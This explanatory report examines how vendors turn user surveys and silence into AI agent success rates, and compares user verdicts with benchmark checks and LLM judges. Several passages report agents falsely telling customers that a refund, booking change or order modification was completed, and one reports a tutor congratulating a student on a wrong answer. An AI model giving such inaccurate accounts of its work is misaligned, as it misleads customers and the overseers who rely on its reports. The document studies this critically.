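# How far AI agent success rates based on user self-report can be trusted

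## How users' answers become an agent's success rate

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user, such as changing a booking, issuing a refund or fixing a piece of code. Companies that sell or deploy agents often publish a success rate, and many of these figures are based on what users say afterwards, such as a yes to "was your issue resolved?", a score out of five or a thumbs up. Most of this practice comes from customer service, where companies surveyed callers long before they used AI. The published figures can be high. The CEO of Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, says AI already does up to 90% of its customer service (Tutova, 2026). Fin, a company formerly called Intercom, makes similar software and an AI agent also named Fin. Salesforce, which completed its purchase of the company in September 2026, puts the agent's average resolution rate at 76% (Salesforce,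 2026).

Whoever sets these definitions of success also determines how much companies pay. Fin charges $0.99 for each outcome, and in November 2026 Zendesk announced plans that charge companies only for the outcomes they receive.

Strictly speaking, a self-reported success rate is the share of survey respondents who say the agent did what they needed. But a lot happens between a user's experience and that percentage, and some rates that look like user reports include very few answers from users.

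### What users are asked

Ada, another seller of customer-service agents, offers nearly the whole range of questions in one product. Ada's *CSAT survey configuration* lists them (CSAT, short for customer satisfaction, is the industry's name for a satisfaction rating):

- A resolution question, which asks whether the agent resolved the user's issue. The user answers yes or no.
- A satisfaction rating, on five points, ten points, five emoji faces, or a thumb up or down.
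- An effort score, from the question "How easy was it to get the help you needed today?"
- A likelihood to recommend the company, from 0 to 10. This feeds the net promoter score (NPS), which is the percentage of customers answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 0 to 6.

Only the resolution question is about whether the agent completed the task. A customer can find an agent quick, easy to use and pleasant even if it booked the wrong flight.

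Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often apply to a single message rather than the whole conversation. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, users can rate each response this way, and the dashboard counts the ratings, according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*. A thumbs up for a clear explanation early in a conversation doesn't show whether the agent later completed the user's refund.

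Companies also turn the same ratings into different numbers. Ada counts a 3 out of 5 as a negative review. Microsoft treats a 3 as neutral and reports the average score. Fin reports the percentage of ratings that fall on the top two of five faces, as Sher explains in the help article *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT*. If 100 customers gave 60 fives, 20 threes and 20 ones, Fin's method would give 60%. Microsoft's would give 3.8 out of 5, which a hasty reader might convert to 76%.

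Outside customer service, the questions can be even vaguer. Anthropic asks programmers using its coding agent, Claude Code, "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* calls the result a simple product satisfaction metric. That description seems right, because a programmer's answer might not reflect whether the session produced working code.

### Where a case can drop out

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday, and the agent replies that it has done so. Several more steps must happen before her case counts toward a success rate.

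The software first has to detect that the task has ended. People seldom say they have finished; they just stop typing, so vendors use timers. Fin waits 24 hours after the agent's last answer and Zendesk waits 72, while an active Copilot Studio session times out after 30 minutes. The agent's last message can matter as much as the timer. If it was a question ("morning or evening?") and the customer didn't reply, Fin treats the conversation as abandoned and records no resolution.

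Next, the company has to invite her to answer, and the default settings strongly affect who gets asked. Microsoft's *Work with system topics* describes the standard ending of a Copilot Studio conversation. The agent asks "Did that answer your question?" A customer who picks Yes gets the satisfaction question, while one who picks No goes to the escalation path, which is meant to lead to a human. So unless the company changes this path, the satisfaction scores it collects there come only from people who have just said that the agent answered their question.

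Fin gives the company more control over when the survey is sent. According to Sher, a company can send it when a customer gives positive feedback, when the customer goes quiet after an answer, or in both cases, and can also add a survey to the handover to human staff. A company that picks only the first option, and adds nothing at the handover, will hear only from customers who have already written something like "that helped". Customers who came through Instagram, Facebook or text message get no survey. Ada lets companies write rules that suppress the survey for certain users, and its documentation gives the example of a customer whose handover failed to reach a human. That is a bad moment to ask for a rating, but the rule excludes a customer who probably has more to complain about than most.

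The user then has to see or hear the question. Ada's chat survey appears when she closes the chat. On the phone, she may have to wait for it. Google Cloud's *CSAT Survey for IVR Calls* proposes an announcement asking callers to stay on the line afterwards and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 on the dial pad. Giga, which makes voice agents, has the agent ask "Did we resolve your issue today?" before the call ends, and logs the reply as yes, no or unclear. A caller who hangs up before the question gets it by text message within 12 hours, according to Giga's *Introducing DWR surveys* (2025). Answers by text may be better informed, because a caller still on the line has only the agent's word that her flight has been changed, while one who gets a text that evening may have checked her booking. Giga's dashboard shows the response rates for voice and text separately.

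She may then ignore the question, as most people seem to. Fin's marketing page *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* puts response rates for satisfaction surveys at around 2–8% of conversations.

Even when a user answers a survey, her answer may not be counted. When an Ada survey in web chat contains any required question, the software saves nothing until the user presses Submit. In Ada's messaging channels, a rating that the user selects but never submits is in most cases either lost or kept as a partial response, and the completed total excludes partial responses. Both good and bad ratings can be lost this way, so the effect on the overall score depends on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to submit.

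### What companies count when nobody answers

Since so few people answer, vendors have written rules for silence, and for many published rates these rules matter more than the survey does.

Fin counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, and as assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours after the agent's last answer counts as leaving. Fin charges $0.99 for either kind, at most once per conversation, and reverses the charge if the customer later returns to that conversation for more help.

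"Confirmed" means less than it seems to. The customer need not have answered a survey, because Fin accepts a reply such as "Ok thanks", which a polite person might also type before giving up and phoning instead. Resolutions can also be assumed, and according to Fin's help page, the company using Fin pays when a frustrated customer just leaves. The company does not pay if the agent detects the frustration and hands the customer to a human, and Fin advises companies to set up rules so that this happens more often.

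A conversation can count as resolved even when human staff step in. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, if Fin has given an answer and has not itself escalated, the resolution stands when a staff member takes over or closes the conversation. A conversation can also count as resolved, and be charged for, after the customer has asked for a person, if Fin responds by asking for some information first and the customer goes quiet without supplying it. In February 2025, a Fin customer posting as bosbeest complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that staff would correct a wrong answer before the user could click through to a human, and the conversation was still recorded as an assumed resolution. That is one user's account on a forum, but the current rules appear to allow the same result.

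According to its own documentation, Fin counts inactivity timeouts as resolutions, but its marketing gives a different impression. In *AI Resolution Rate*, the company claims to count only "genuine, positive resolutions" and advises buyers to ask other vendors whether they count inactivity timeouts.

Microsoft makes much the same distinction but uses different names. A session is "Resolved confirmed" if the user says it was a success. For agents that use generative AI to plan their steps, a session is "Resolved implied" if it times out with no plan still waiting for the user's input.

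After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, Zendesk also has a large language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent met the request. Zendesk calls the conversations that pass "verified resolutions" and the ones that fail "contained resolutions", and it bills only for the verified ones. This is better than trusting silence alone, since an obviously useless exchange should fail. But "verified" is too strong a word, because an LLM judge (a language model asked to score a conversation or its outcome) that sees only the text cannot check the airline's database. If the agent wrote "I've moved you to Thursday" and the booking system rejected the change, the conversation may still pass. There is also a conflict of interest when a vendor's model grades the vendor's own agent and the vendor is paid for each pass. Fin fairly makes this criticism of its competitors.

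On May 18, 2026, Zendesk began rolling out a change to its headline figure, the automated resolution rate. The denominator is still every conversation, including those with only small talk and those that went to human staff. The numerator used to count only verified resolutions. It now also counts contained resolutions, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), so the rate includes conversations that did not pass Zendesk's own LLM judge. The company told customers that they might see an increase. It also shows the two kinds of resolution separately and is recalculating up to two years of past data, so a dashboard screenshot from last year uses a different formula from this year's dashboard. In Zendesk's guide *What is AI resolution rate and how to measure it*, last updated on May 19, Marshall warns that some platforms make their AI look stronger by counting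 abandoned chats as resolutions.

### One log, many percentages

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the result. An AI agent has 10,000 conversations in a month, and 7,500 of them end without a human taking over. The company asks every user whether their issue was resolved. Of the 1,000 who answer, 850 say yes.

| What the company divides | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes answers, out of all answers | 850 ÷ 1,000 | 85% |
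| Conversations with no handover, out of all conversations | 7,500 ÷ 10,000 | 75% |
| Successes confirmed by the user, out of all conversations | 850 ÷ 10,000 | 8.5% |

All three figures are calculated correctly, and a company could present any of them as its "success rate", but only the 85% is strictly a self-reported success rate. The 75% doesn't use users' opinions. Workato's *AgentX Support* uses the same formula for what the software company calls its self-service rate, the percentage of conversations "resolved" without a handover, though it lists customer-confirmed resolutions separately. Salesforce also tracks "resolutions", meaning interactions that ended without a handoff, separately from customer-confirmed ones. The 8.5% treats the 9,000 users who didn't answer as though each had reported a failure, so it is no more the real success rate than the other two.

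The vendors' rules produce other figures from the same month. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 1,000 answers came from the 7,500 conversations with no handover, that every silent user among the rest had received an answer, and that nobody came back. Under Fin's rules, the company would have 850 confirmed resolutions and 6,500 assumed from silence, a total of 7,350 and a success rate of 73.5%. The assumed resolutions would make up 88% of the successes and, at $0.99 each, about $6,400 of a bill of roughly $7,300.

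If Zendesk's judge had passed 6,000 of the 7,500, the automated resolution rate would have been 60% under the old formula and 75% under the new one.

The denominator can change too. Fin calculates its resolution rate out of the conversations in which its agent was involved, and in the summer of 2026 the company narrowed "involved" to conversations in which the agent attempted an answer. If 1,000 of the month's customers had demanded a human before asking anything, leaving them out would reduce the denominator to 9,000 conversations and raise the rate from 73.5% to 82%. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since the agent never had a chance to help them. A reader who sees the rate rise from one quarter to the next should check whether the agent improved or the denominator shrank.

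### Done, believed done, and pleased

A reader can't tell from the invented log how many flights moved to Thursday, because a single "success rate" doesn't distinguish whether the task was done, whether the user believed it was done, and whether the user was pleased.

A customer's answers may not match whether the agent completed the task. The agent may tell her that her flight has moved when it has not. She believes it, says yes to the resolution question, gives five stars, and finds out at the airport. Her answer is a false yes, meaning a report of success when the task failed. Or the agent may move the flight correctly, but the confirmation email goes to her spam folder, so she says no about a task that succeeded. She may also know that everything worked but give two stars because the airline charged her $150 for the change. In other cases, the company and the customer disagree about what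 the task was. If the airline's policy forbids the refund that a customer wants, an agent that politely refuses has done its job, but the customer will reasonably say that the issue was not resolved.

The resolution question mainly measures whether users believe their issue was resolved, and Giga openly presents its survey as a way to learn this. Satisfaction ratings mainly measure how pleased users were. The rate of conversations without handover measures neither of these, nor whether the task was done, though it does show the company how much work its human staff were spared. To learn whether the task was done, somebody has to check the result itself, such as the final state of the booking database. Success established by such a check, without relying on the user's opinion, is verified success. Zendesk's "verified resolutions" do not qualify because they don't include a check of the database.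 *AI agent metrics*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has separate entries for thumbs ratings, handoffs, and the "goal success rate", for which an LLM judge reviews the complete record of a session and decides whether the agent achieved what the customer wanted.

The underlying issue is construct validity, the term researchers who design tests and questionnaires use for whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. It is separate from precision. If the 1,000 answers in the example were a random sample of users, the 85% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, and 100,000 answers would reduce that to a fraction of a point. The company would then know very precisely what share of users say yes, but it would have learned nothing more about how often those users had their booking changed. Validity also depends on what the measure is used for. The same 85% might be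 a good measure of whether customers leave feeling helped but a poor measure of whether the agent can safely handle refunds without supervision.

Evaluators disagree about how to handle this. Some accept the user's answer, arguing that the person who had the problem is the best judge of whether it has gone away. Others verify outcomes independently and stop treating the survey as evidence about the task. A middle position keeps the survey but adjusts the results for users who never answered and for the error rate among those who did.

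## The case for taking the user's word

If success means that an AI agent did what the user needed, then only the user knows everything that success required, which is the main argument for taking her word. A customer who asks an airline's agent to move her flight to Thursday usually has other needs too. She may have to land before dinner or want to keep the aisle seat she paid for, and not have thought to mention either. A check on the booking database can confirm that she is on a Thursday flight, but it will miss a midnight arrival unless whoever wrote the check thought to include arrival times.

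In real conversations, users mention many of their needs late. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who receives a chart and then asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. A grader who had seen only the first message might well have passed both the chart and the recipe.

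Evaluators can write some unstated wishes into a check. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks in which an agent may overstep while doing what the user asked. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11am. The meeting includes people from outside the company, and under the benchmark's rules, an agent exceeds its authority if it sends them invitations to the new time without being asked. That is a sensible default, but some users would want the invitations sent, and the author of the check can't know whether a given user is one of them.

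The argument requires only that users make fewer mistakes than whatever would replace them, and automatic checks of agents' work are often wrong.

### 451 people playing customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou et al., 2026) directly compares users' verdicts with those of an automatic check. The study started from τ-bench, a benchmark that tests customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. Each task has a written instruction describing the customer's goal, a database of flights or orders, and company policies that the agent must follow. Normally, a simulated user (a language model playing the customer) chats with the agent, and a program then checks whether the final state of the database matches the one the task's author expected. The agent passes if it does.

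Zhou and colleagues kept the tasks and the check but replaced the simulated user with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and had them play the customer in 165 tasks. Three separate groups covered the same tasks, which gave 495 conversations, all with one agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each participant then answered the question "Did the agent successfully complete your task?" by choosing one of five verdicts:

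- No, because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained
- No, the task failed
- Partially
- Yes, the task was complete
- Fully, and the agent exceeded expectations

The automatic check passed 63.6% of the conversations. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successes, and 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

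| | User reported success | User reported failure or partial success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 211 | 104 | 315 |
| Check failed | 127 | 53 | 180 |
| Total | 338 | 157 | 495 |

The table assumes that "partially" counts as a non-success in both rows, though the paper states this only for the conversations that passed the check. On that assumption, participants and the check disagreed in 231 of the 495 conversations, or 47%. Participants were, if anything, slightly more likely to report success when the check recorded a failure (71%) than when it recorded a pass (67%). Participants reported success in 68% of conversations and the check recorded a pass in 64%, so they would agree about 55% of the time if their verdicts were unrelated, slightly more than the 53% observed.

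Yet the overall success rates look similar, at 68% according to users and 64% according to the check. A company that compared only these totals would conclude that its survey worked well.

Participants also rated the agent on qualities such as efficiency, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. The ratings were almost the same whether or not the conversation passed the check. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the check misses what users care about. It could also mean that users' ratings barely depend on whether the booking changed.

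The study's evidence against simulated users is clearer. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 language models as customers, and with most of the general-purpose ones the agent passed more often than it did with people, at rates of up to 77.8%. The models were too helpful. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a participant returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, polite sentences and finished in three. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it rated the agent as much more human-like than participants had, but slightly less successful. So language models are a poor replacement for users' own verdicts, even if those verdicts are flawed.

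### How a check can fail a correct answer

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defends τ-bench's method on the grounds that comparing databases gives "unambiguous success criteria" and removes subjectivity. The comparison is unambiguous, but a person had to decide what the database should look like at the end, so the verdict can be wrong if that decision was wrong.

Correct refusals are one source of disagreement between users and the check. Some τ-bench tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should refuse and leave the database alone, and the check then records a pass even if the customer says no. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 81% of the conversations in which participants chose the policy verdict had passed the check. The 33% figure seems to include these conversations. If so, part of it comes from participants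 and the check counting a justified refusal differently, rather than from a dispute about what happened.

A database also stays unchanged if the agent does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while a real agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Almost any customer would be a better judge here than the database check, because someone who received only blank replies would not say that the agent had helped.

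Checks also reject good work when an agent solves a problem in a way the check's designer didn't foresee. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task and the check missed it, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken, as when an agent had to display the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery. On OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a computer, 14% of the audited failures were valid alternative solutions. On WorkArena, which inspects particular records and fields in business software, Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among the 24 they audited, probably because there are fewer correct ways to fill in a form than to edit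 a document. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how often these checks pass bad work.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the full records of 496 agent runs on four benchmarks. In one run, a customer who was cancelling two flight reservations asked what her other upcoming flights cost. She had two left, at $402 and $306, and the agent told her $708. The check failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling. In another run, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either one. That run passed because the database hadn't changed and the scoring rules didn't explicitly require a return.

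Both runs come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the experts overturned 11 of 112 verdicts, eight that had wrongly failed the agent and three that had wrongly passed it. LiveMCPBench uses a language model as the grader instead, and the experts disagreed with 30.5% of the verdicts. Scores from 23 runs of the same LiveMCPBench setup ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though some of that spread comes from the agent, which also behaves differently from run to run.

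Evaluators can repair many of these faults. On a newer benchmark, *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that does nothing passes none of 397 tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, which first checks the facts in the database and uses an LLM judge only for things like the quality of an explanation. Its verdicts matched experts' verdicts in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it wrongly recorded a failure. The faults are a good reason to audit a check before trusting it, but they don't show that users generally judge better than checks do.

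### Who was right in the disputed conversations

The disagreement in the study by Zhou and colleagues doesn't show which side was right. To settle that, a third party would have to read each disputed conversation alongside the database, and they report no such review. The experts who worked for Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per run, and at that pace the 231 disputes would take only around 42 hours.

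Errors in the check probably account for some of the disputes. If τ-bench's check were wrong about 10% of the time, as the experts found on τ²-bench, it would have been wrong in around 50 of the 495 conversations, which would explain roughly a fifth of the disputes. The estimate is crude because the τ²-bench audit used a later version of the benchmark and a different agent.

Real people can also make the check less accurate than it would be with a simulated user. Suppose the instruction tells a participant to get a refund to her credit card, but she accepts the agent's offer of a gift card instead. The agent has done what she agreed to, but the database doesn't match the state that the task's author expected. Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to screen out careless role-playing. It agreed with labels from one of the paper's authors on 43 of 51 test conversations, so some of these cases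 may have slipped through. They also acknowledge that τ-bench's known faults could affect their absolute figures.

Even allowing generously for all this, users were probably wrong to report success in many of the 127 conversations that failed the check but satisfied the user. An agent's closing message could mislead them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents failed τ²-bench conversations that end with assurances such as "your refund of $245 has been processed" when no refund went through. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues could see some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which is more than most airline customers see, so ordinary customers may be easier to mislead.

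But the study is also a poor test of the case for trusting users, which it seems to weaken. The best reason to trust users is that they know things about their goals that they never said. These participants had almost no such knowledge, because their goals were written for them and came with the benchmark, as did the expected outcome. None of them had bought the ticket or would take the flight. The study therefore couldn't have shown private knowledge improving users' verdicts. Participants also had less reason to be careful than someone waiting for $245 of her own money, who might check her bank statement before answering a survey.

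The participants answered a better survey than real customers usually get. A yes-or-no question about whether the issue was resolved doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure, while the five verdicts separate refusals from other failures, though imperfectly. No verdict fits an agent that refused correctly but explained the refusal badly, and the top verdict, that the agent exceeded expectations, combines success with how pleased the customer was.

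### What users write when something is wrong

Besides answering surveys, users complain during conversations, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether those complaints contain information that a language model lacks. They took 1,000 pieces of critical feedback from real chatbot conversations and had two models try to improve the answer that drew each complaint, once with the complaint in view and once without it. Another model judged whether the new answer fixed the problem. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller, Qwen3-8B, fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

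Don-Yehiya and colleagues then showed an LLM judge both new answers, without the complaint, and asked which was better. They focused on cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, so the judge should have chosen it every time. For the larger model's answers, the judge chose it in 34% of cases and chose the other answer in 63%. For the smaller model's, it chose the fixed answer in 54%. The researchers think the judge gave too much weight to style, because the answers written without the complaint were more polished but made fewer substantive changes.

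They also found that a model judges worse on problems it would have failed to solve itself. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in a controlled version of the test, it picked the right answer 88% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, and 72% of the time on problems it could fix only with a user's comment. This is a risk for a company that replaces its survey with an LLM judge, especially if the judge is about as capable as the agent, because both may well miss the same mistakes, which a user might have caught.

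The figures from real conversations are less reliable than they appear. The judge counted a problem as fixed if the new answer addressed the user's complaint. This favors a model that has read the complaint, and it counts a change as a fix even when the user was mistaken. Human annotators who reviewed a sample often disagreed with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

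In a controlled version, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model plant errors in them, for example by swapping a cause with its effect. They could score the fixes more reliably because they knew what the errors were, and kappa rose to 0.81. Comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. But a language model with full information about the error wrote those comments, so this result doesn't involve real users.

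How much a comment helped also depended on what it contained. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of planted errors each model fixed, compared with no comment.

| Comment | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to fix the error | +9 | +32 |
| Points out the problem only | +6 | +17 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |

A "no" to a resolution question is about as informative as a comment that just says "wrong". A rating of 2 out of 5 may be less informative, since the customer could be unhappy about the price. These experiments therefore give good reason to read what users write, but much less reason to trust a success rate calculated from yes-or-no answers.

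They also leave out most of the private knowledge that the case for users depends on. Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed any complaint that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, such as the one about vegan pasta. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained. This filter makes sense for improving a model that serves everybody, but the discarded complaints are valuable for deciding whether one user's request succeeded, because they contain the requirements that no outside grader could have guessed.

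Liu and colleagues had earlier found less hopeful results. They identified complaints in two large collections of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from scratch or using the complaint. On one collection, a scoring model rated the answer that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when it was also given the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, training on answers that used the complaints beat training on answers from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, training on answers that used the complaints did worse in all four, scoring 31.8 instead of 51.7 in one of them.

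Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring for the earlier result, and their experiments make that plausible. But the scorer's ignorance of the user's complaint can't be the whole explanation, because the 48% comes from a scorer that had been told the complaint. The models that Liu and colleagues trained were also small and are now several generations old. In any case, feedback can be a poor training signal and still be accurate about the conversation it came from. If a user correctly points out that a pasta recipe isn't vegan as she needed, a model trained on her feedback may wrongly learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

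The praise that Liu and colleagues found is a more serious problem for success rates. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In examples the researchers read, users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the praised requests in one collection were jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. These users knew their goals and got what they wanted. A customer who talks an airline's agent into a refund the policy forbids would also say, truthfully, that her issue was resolved, but the airline would have good reason to count that conversation as a failure.

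## The case for verifying outcomes instead

The opposing view is that a survey measures how customers felt, and that a company needs a separate check to learn whether the agent did its job. Supporters of this view usually still want the survey, because customers are the best source on whether the agent was slow or rude, and an airline can lose customers over that even if the agent changes every booking correctly. But these supporters judge success by what Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the outcome, such as whether a reservation exists in the database.

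Researchers separated satisfaction from success long before AI agents existed. The international standard on usability, ISO 9241-11, lists effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) used raw data from 73 studies of people using software to calculate how strongly the three were correlated. The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was only 0.164, so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

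Hornbæk and Law also describe an earlier analysis that seems to contradict theirs. Nielsen and Levy looked at 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of cases, users preferred the system they performed best with. Both results can be true, because ratings may be a fair guide to which of two systems is better but a poor guide to whether one person completed one task. Research on AI agents shows much the same pattern.

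### Three readers, 150 conversations

The most direct evidence on agents comes from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study that tested 14 models from six providers on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Most models ran at two levels of randomness, which gave 25 agent configurations. The agents had about 3,700 conversations with simulated users, and the benchmark's check decided whether each task succeeded. The check uses only fixed rules for airline tasks. For retail tasks, a language model also grades some statements, but this changed the result in only 4.5% of the conversations where it applied.

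Three lay people scored a smaller sample of 150 transcripts, which appear to come from a separate set of conversations. That set used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 settings, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired, for example by cutting the agent's messages short. Each rater read all 150 transcripts and scored them from 1 to 7 without knowing the setting or whether the task had succeeded. They saw only what a customer would see in the chat. Their satisfaction scores agreed well (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

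Bodhwani and colleagues counted a conversation as satisfying if the panel gave it at least 5. The published totals imply the following split.

| Panel's satisfaction rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All 150 | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% failure rate among conversations rated satisfying mostly reflects how many failures the sample contained. The failure rate of the whole sample, known as the base rate, was 57.3%. If the raters had tossed coins, about 57% of the conversations they called satisfying would also have failed, so a rating of 5 or more gave no information about whether the task had succeeded. The 57.5% figure therefore doesn't carry over to a live service with a different base rate. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, an equally uninformative rating would leave failures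 in about 10% of the satisfying conversations.

A second statistic, the AUC, uses the whole rating scale instead of a cutoff at 5. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance. The panel's AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance, though the difference may well be noise.

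The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. Each score's correlation with success was between -0.17 and 0.17, and 56% to 64% of the conversations that did well on each scale had failed. The scores moved so closely together that Bodhwani and colleagues treat them as roughly one impression, that the conversation felt good, so these results are weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be.

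A failed task can feel good. In one example, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, v-neck and polyester. The agent reported that it had completed both modifications, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. But the agent had left a pending order unchanged, which nobody could have known from reading the chat.

Another of the paper's examples is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the crippled settings stopped each conversation after six steps, before the agent could change anything. It completed none of its tasks, yet its average satisfaction rating was 4.64, the second highest of the 12 settings and well above the 3.24 of a setting that completed 68%. But 4.64 is still below the cutoff for a satisfying conversation, and the other three crippled settings received the three lowest ratings, so the raters did notice some breakdowns. A real customer would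 probably have noticed this one too, because someone whose airline chat stops before the agent changes her ticket knows she still has the old one.

The raters were readers with no money at stake and no account to check. Their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", with a warning that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. This makes it less surprising that their ratings didn't follow the outcome. Nobody asked them whether the issue had been resolved, so the study provides evidence about satisfaction ratings but little direct evidence about users' reports of resolution. Zhou and colleagues asked people who had played the customers themselves about task completion, and also found almost no relationship between their answers and the database check. Each study partly fills the other's gap, but both used invented customers and neither tested a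 live service.

The sample is also small. With 40 satisfying conversations, the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from roughly 42% to 71%, so knowing the rating could still help modestly. Errors in the automatic check, like those Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier benchmark, could also hide part of a real relationship.

Bodhwani and colleagues found satisfied users with wrong answers on a second benchmark, in which an AI tutor teaches mathematics. Of 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, for a total of 330, but then said the answer was 165 and congratulated the student, who rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Without the failure rate for all the tutoring conversations, though, it is impossible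 to tell whether high ratings were any guide to correct answers.

### Comparing one agent with another

Satisfaction works better for comparing agents by their averages. For each of the 25 agents, Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model play an ordinary shopper, read only the visible chat and rate how the conversation felt. The average ratings they list have a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the agents' success rates (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) studied human users and reports a correlation of 0.87, across several voice models, between average satisfaction and the share of task steps that the model verifiably completed.

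*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from a live service, a card-delivery agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank. The deployed versions in which LLM judges found fewer failures also earned higher recommendation scores from customers. But the first version could only look up help articles and transfer customers to human staff, while later ones could track a delivery and send a new card, an improvement large enough to show up on almost any measure.

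Even if average satisfaction puts agents in roughly the right order, it can't supply a success rate. In the Amazon study, one configuration of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 77%, but the simulated shopper gave them nearly the same average satisfaction scores, 5.60 and 5.56 respectively.

### What an LLM judge needs

Many companies can't check a database after every conversation, so they use a language model to judge success instead. How well this works depends partly on what the model can see. Bodhwani and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both as the simulated shopper and as an operations supervisor. As the supervisor, it saw the customer's goal and every tool call (each request the agent sent to the company's systems), and it scored policy compliance and task resolution first.

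| Opus 4.8 as judge, across the 25 agents | Failures among conversations rated 5 or higher | Failures among all conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, visible chat only | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Supervisor, with goal and tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The supervisor halved the failure rate, which is useful, but 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had still failed. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7. It did much worse on what appears to be the panel's own sample, where 30 of the 63 conversations it accepted (47.6%) had failed, against a base rate of 57.3%. Comparing its 20.0% with the panel's 57.5% is misleading because the two samples had very different numbers of failures.

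The supervisor's ranking of the 25 agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates, but it was less accurate when two agents were close. Among the 87 pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse agent higher in 27, or 31%, compared with less than 1% of pairs with larger gaps. A company deciding whether to replace last month's version of its agent will often be comparing two agents this close.

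Some of the 31% error rate may come from noise in the measured success rates rather than from the judge. Each agent's measured rate had a standard error of three to six percentage points, which is too large to tell with confidence which of two close agents is better. The 31% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 50%. Averaging four judges gave exactly the same error rate because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Letting the judge decline to rank pairs with very similar scores cut the error rate to about 15%, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

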